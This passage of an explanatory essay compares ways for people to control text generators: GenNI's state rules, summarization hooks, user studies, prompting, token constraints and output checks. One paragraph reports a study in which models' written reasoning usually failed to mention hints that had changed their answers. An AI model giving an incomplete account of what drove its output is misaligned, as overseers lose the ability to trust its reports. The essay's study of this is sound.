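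GenNI combines the training method of one paper with the table matching of the other, and neither paper tested that combination. The models in the papers' tests also selected their own states, so the scores don't measure quality under a user's rule. BLEU doesn't measure accuracy either. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) concludes that comparing generated descriptions with human-written ones isn't enough to judge whether they are faithful to the table.

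### Rules bind states, not words

GenNI's main limit is that a rule restricts the states, but the model still generates the words. In one of the paper's screenshots, the sentence for a restaurant called Homer fits Alice's merged rule, but the model prints a placeholder for an unknown word instead of the name, followed by "is a pub".

The earlier models made worse mistakes. Li and Rush fixed the states in advance for a coffee shop called Clowns near Clare Hall, and one result was "Clare Hall is a 5 star coffee shop near to Clowns". In an example from Fu and colleagues, the table lists a family-friendly coffee shop rated 1 out of 5. The generated text puts the rating state in a sensible place but gives the rating as 5 out of 5 and describes the shop as "not children friendly".

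The architect's rule for family-friendliness can't rule out that last mistake because "not" is optional, so the rule accepts the sentence with or without it, whatever the table contains. The forecasts were correct because the model produced the right version, but it might produce the wrong one for a different restaurant.

States are most reliable when the text copies the table. Li and Rush measured the share of words generated under a field's state that appeared in that field's table entry. It was 100% for restaurants, excluding the family-friendliness field, but 83% for a more varied dataset of biographies.

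Rules about the words themselves would be stricter, and constrained decoding today often uses such rules. Language models can also write a conventional program. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), several agents wrote and tested a rule-based text generator in Python. Annotators found no invented facts in 100 of its outputs, though 6% left something out, and they rated it about as fluent as two neural systems. Two software engineers found the line of code behind a given word in about ten seconds on average. Such a program would give Alice the precision of templates without the work of writing them, which weakens the case for a neural model with control states.

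### From single decisions to reusable rules

Anna's selection in CSI:Summarization affects one summary of one article. GenNI lets the user work on a rule instead of on each text, which allows the bulk processing that Gehrmann and colleagues had excluded. Like Anna's selection, the rule leaves the network's parameters unchanged, but it affects every later description.

This means each decision, good or bad, affects more texts. Anna spoils only one summary if she deselects the wrong sentence, and she can see the result. But if Alice deploys the merged rule, the text for every restaurant with a one-word name may lose the food type. Her forecasts cover only the rows she looks at, so she is most likely to miss the rare cases.

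GenNI is also harder to use. Anna clicks on sentences from her own article, while a technical editor has to understand colored graphs and perhaps regular expressions. Strobelt and his co-authors assume that people can write more general rules with states than with words. They didn't test this with technical editors, since the only user in their use cases designs models.

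## What user studies show, and how control works with prompted models

The evidence in the 2019 and 2021 papers comes from Anna's scenario, internal tests and GenNI's two use cases, not from a controlled user study. Gehrmann and colleagues end their paper by calling for "nuanced evaluation strategies" that can detect whether an interface biases its users toward what the model has learned.

To test a hook directly, researchers would give some people a model with the hook and others the same model without it, keep the rest of the interface the same, and compare the results. Judges would check whether the texts followed people's choices, whether the texts were accurate, and whether different people's texts became more alike. None of the studies below isolates a hook this way, but several test similar designs.

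### Does choosing the content help?

*SummHelper* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool much like CSI:Summarization. One model suggests important sentences in an article, the user accepts, rejects or adds highlights, and a second model summarizes the highlighted text. The highlights work much like a hook, and the second model learned during training to use them. The interface also shows which passages match each summary sentence. It finds them by comparing word sequences, a much simpler method than CSI:Summarization's backward model. The team also tried matching by meaning, but this added little and was much slower.

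In the first test, six people played intern journalists and summarized two news articles each. They gave the tool usability scores between 67.5 and 95 out of 100, averaging 86.7. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the summaries 4.7 for covering the highlights and 4.2 for sticking to them. The summary ratings bear directly on control, but they are users' impressions rather than measurements of how much unselected content got in.

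Six other people then compared SummHelper with ordinary post-editing, in which they corrected an automatic summary. They preferred SummHelper, especially for controlling and checking what the summary included. They took longer with it, 11.1 minutes on average compared with 7.0, but worked more carefully. They read the article closely and often kept only part of a suggested highlight, whereas when post-editing they mostly skimmed the article and accepted the summary with few changes.

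The highlights may not explain the preference. The post-editing version also used a different summarizer and didn't show matching passages, and either difference could be the cause. The researchers also relied on participants' opinions and had no independent judges grade the summaries.

*ConceptEVA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows users a map of the concepts in a research paper. When a user selects concepts, the program collects related sentences and passes them to the summarizer. This changes the model's input, so it needs no hook. Twelve people, mostly doctoral students, summarized a paper by hand and later again with the tool. Eight were more satisfied with the steered summary than with the one they had written themselves. Ten rated a fully automatic summary below their own, so human involvement seems to have mattered.

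However, every participant wrote by hand first, so they had already practiced when they used the tool. They could also edit the tool's text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of choosing concepts from that of rewriting sentences. One participant deleted the whole automatic summary, pulled in new sentences and wrote some of the text from scratch.

The tool helped less with critique. Participants struggled to add a paper's weaknesses or compare it with other research, because selecting concepts only retrieves what the paper already contains. Anna would have the same problem if she wanted to point out in her summary something missing from her article.

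People were more positive about ConceptEVA's summaries when they didn't know the field well. One participant said that in a familiar area they would prefer to write the summary themselves. This makes the 2019 warning about bias more serious, since the people who rely most on a model may be the least able to notice its influence on them.

### Which controls people want

For *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022), Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues reviewed 70 papers, identified five ways of working with a summarizer, and interviewed 16 people about them. In the review, they classed both CSI:Summarization and GenNI as "guiding model output", where a person states preferences and the model returns a final text. This description omits the back-and-forth that both systems allow.

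The prototype for this category let people highlight important passages and set the summary's length and style. Most participants liked the control, but some objected that they couldn't edit the result. Participants also complained about a prototype that updated the rest of the summary after each edit. One called it stressful because changing a single word could change everything. CSI:Summarization avoids this by generating text only on request. Another participant wanted to see which parts of the article a summary emphasized, which is roughly what the red underlines show.

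The researchers ran no model in these interviews and prepared the outputs themselves, so that a model's flaws wouldn't affect people's reactions. Some participants still said that playing with the settings could help them trust the AI. Since the settings didn't control any AI, a feeling of control is poor evidence that a hook works.

The interface in *generAItor* (Spinner and colleagues, 2024) did connect people to real models. It shows the tree of texts that beam search explores, as one view in GenNI does, and lets users choose a branch or edit a word. Six non-experts tried it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and four linguists used it to study a larger one. All ten found it easy to use, and the non-experts said the alternatives gave them ideas. But they disliked the manual effort, and one felt the model was "working against him". Participants suggested showing whole sentences instead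 of single words.

The tree shows real steps in the search and works with any model that outputs word probabilities, without retraining. But the steps are too small for most writers. This supports the argument for hooks, which let people work with larger units such as passages or table fields. The support is only indirect because the study didn't compare the tree with another interface.

### What happens when the AI makes the plan

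A larger experiment is relevant to the worry that a model leads its users. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and, on a second day, another with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly assigned the students to three ways of dividing the second day's work with the AI. They measured how alike the stories were by turning each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing it with its group's average, with a maximum similarity score of 1.

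| Design | Idea and outline | Draft and edits | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | Student | Student | 0.647 |
| Human Creativity | Student | AI, with student approval | 0.710 |
| Copilot | Both | Both | 0.743 |
| Human Confirmation | AI, with student approval | AI, with student approval | 0.779 |

The stories were most alike when the AI made the plan. The change in quality between the two days was 0.43 points lower with Human Confirmation than with Copilot, on a seven-point scale. Total writing time didn't differ significantly among the three designs, even though some gave students a larger role.

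Even students who planned their own stories wrote more similar ones with AI than without it, so control over the plan may reduce the model's influence without removing it. Part of the increase in similarity could have other causes, because everyone wrote without AI first. The comparison between the three AI designs is more reliable because the researchers assigned the designs at random.

Hosanagar and Ahn used the same model throughout and varied who did the work. Their results support giving people control over planning, which is also the purpose of content selection in CSI:Summarization. The results aren't evidence for hooks in particular, because the students gave their outlines to a general-purpose chatbot in plain language.

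### Three ways to control a current model

Developers can control a current model with instructions, constraints on its tokens (the words and word pieces it generates), or checks on the finished output. The table compares a hook with each of these methods.

| Method | What the user can see | Guarantee | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language instructions | The prompt, the output and any plan the model writes | None | None |
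| Token constraints | The permitted format | A completed output fits the format | None |
| Output checks | Which checks passed | An accepted output passed the checks | None, unless a specially trained model does the checking |
| Hook | An intermediate choice, such as the selected sentences | The setting reaches the model, but the text may depart from it | Usually needs a specially trained part |

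Alice could instruct a model to mention only the food and the type of establishment. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (2025) describes prompts as intuitive but sometimes ambiguous or incomplete, and proposes combining them with direct interaction. The interface makes the user's actions part of the instruction, so the user never acts on the model directly. If Anna deselected a sentence in such an interface, the model would receive a request to ignore it. CSI:Summarization instead sets the copying weight of the sentence's words to zero.

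Token constraints are stricter. Before the model picks each token, a program rules out those that would break the required format. IBM's *Mellea*, a Python library for building software around language models, can enforce formats this way. Its introductory example extracts a name and an age from the line "User log 42: Alice is 31 years old." The format guarantees that the age will be a whole number, but the model could still return 42 instead of 31.

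A format can also force mistakes. If it requires an age and the text doesn't give one, the model has to make up a number, as GenNI made up a food type for Strada. A programmer can prevent this by making the field optional or by building a new constraint for each table row. Building one for each row would let Alice require a food type only where the table lists one, which GenNI's constraint graphs can't do.

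According to Mellea's *Requirements system* documentation, the library adds the developer's requirements to the prompt, tests the output, and sends the model a list of any failures with the reasons. By default, it retries up to two times. If the output still fails, the library marks the result as unsuccessful, and the developer's code has to handle that case, according to Mellea's *Handling exceptions* page.

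Rejection sampling is a basic version of this method. *SEVerA* (2026) gives its guarantee that no accepted output falls outside the permitted set, though the model may not produce an acceptable output at all. Developers can save work by checking earlier. In *RefineStat* (2025), a program generates statistical code, tests each fragment, and regenerates only the tokens that caused a failure.

The guarantee is also only as good as the check. Ordinary code can verify that a description contains the restaurant's name, but "sounds welcoming" calls for judgment, usually from another model. Suppose that 10% of drafts break such a requirement and that the checker catches four out of five of them without ever rejecting a good draft. Then 90% of drafts are good and pass, and another 2% are bad and pass anyway. The share of bad texts among the accepted ones is:

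0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 2.2%

Checking has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.2%, but allowing more retries won't lower it further if each new draft has the same chances.

### Have prompts made hooks unnecessary?

The best argument that they have starts with Anna's original problem. She can now paste her corrected summary into a chatbot and ask it to continue from there, change the emphasis, or tell her which parts of the article she has missed. She can also request an outline, change it, and have the model write from the new version. The outline then serves as z in the hook formula, since she can read and set it. *Papers-to-Posts* (2024) presents such an interface, with an interactive outline that helps people summarize long documents.

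Prompting doesn't require a team to create tags or train another network, so it avoids most of the extra work that Gehrmann and colleagues worried about. A user who wants to control the tone instead of the content can just ask. The argument for prompting is strong for a journalist who reads every summary before publishing it.

The strongest counterargument is that an outline may appear to control the text without doing so. A model can depart from an outline it has received, and its written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints and looking at cases where a hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

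Much stronger models have since replaced both, and the experiment concerned reasoning that models write for themselves, not outlines that people edit. Still, it shows that a readable intermediate step can be incomplete without readers being able to tell. If Anna deletes a point from the outline and it disappears from the summary, the outline probably had an effect, but she still doesn't know what else influenced the text. If the edit doesn't work, she has to rephrase her request, which Spinner and colleagues described as refining the prompt "in the hope that the desired output will be generated".

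Hooks have only a limited advantage here, since content that Anna deselects can still reappear and the red underlines don't show how the summarizer worked. But designers know where a hook enters the computation and can measure how often the output doesn't match it.

For Alice, who needs reliable text for thousands of restaurants, token constraints and output checks are now stronger alternatives to a purpose-built hook than prompts are, because they can restrict the words themselves. A hook makes most sense for a choice that code can't check and prompts don't control reliably, if a team can train a model to follow the hook.

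### Strobelt's later work

Soon after GenNI, Strobelt turned to prompts and, with others, built PromptIDE. *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (2022) presents it as a tool for subject experts who don't know how to train models. They try different wordings and answer choices and see how well each version performs. PromptIDE can work with any language model, so designers no longer have to build control into the model.

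Prompting also gives users less insight into the model than a hook does, because they see how a prompt scores but none of the model's intermediate steps. PromptIDE supported only tasks with a known set of answers, so it couldn't be used for writing summaries. Users had to work out for themselves how to improve a prompt that scored badly.

In December 2025, Strobelt and Nathan Fulton gave a workshop on Mellea at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In the abstract, *Introduction to Generative Computing*, they argue that software is hard to debug and maintain when it deals with unpredictable outputs by giving the language model more control. They write that Mellea "restores developer control" by dividing a task into modules with explicit contracts between them. Cox makes the same case in *From Agent Soup to Proper Software Design*, the abstract of another talk at the conference. Neither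 abstract reports a test with developers. IBM acknowledges in *Lab 7*, a Mellea tutorial, that such programs are difficult to write because they mix predictable operations with random ones.

Besides prompts, the approach uses small trained add-ons that specialize a model for one task, which the workshop also covered. According to the abstract of *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, a 2026 ICML talk, these add-ons can match or beat prompting at checking constraints and detecting made-up content, at lower cost. Fulton and Strobelt call their goal "scalable model/application co-design", which recalls the 2019 argument for designing a model together with its interface.

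In a March 2026 interview for *Found his calling* (Möbius, 2026), Strobelt said he wants to break tasks for large models into smaller programs that can run on a laptop. He is also interested in how to rewrite code so that it relies less on probabilities and people can verify the result. With the Charité hospital in Berlin, he is helping to study how to extract information automatically from doctors' notes on cancer treatment.

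This work can be read as moving control from the writer to the programmer, though that interpretation doesn't appear in these sources. Anna operated her hook by clicking on sentences. With Mellea, a developer chooses the requirements, and a writer can change only what the developer makes adjustable. The shift began before Mellea, since GenNI let a technical editor set rules for text that other people would read. A developer could use Mellea to build an interface where Anna sets her own requirements, but she would depend on the developer for it.
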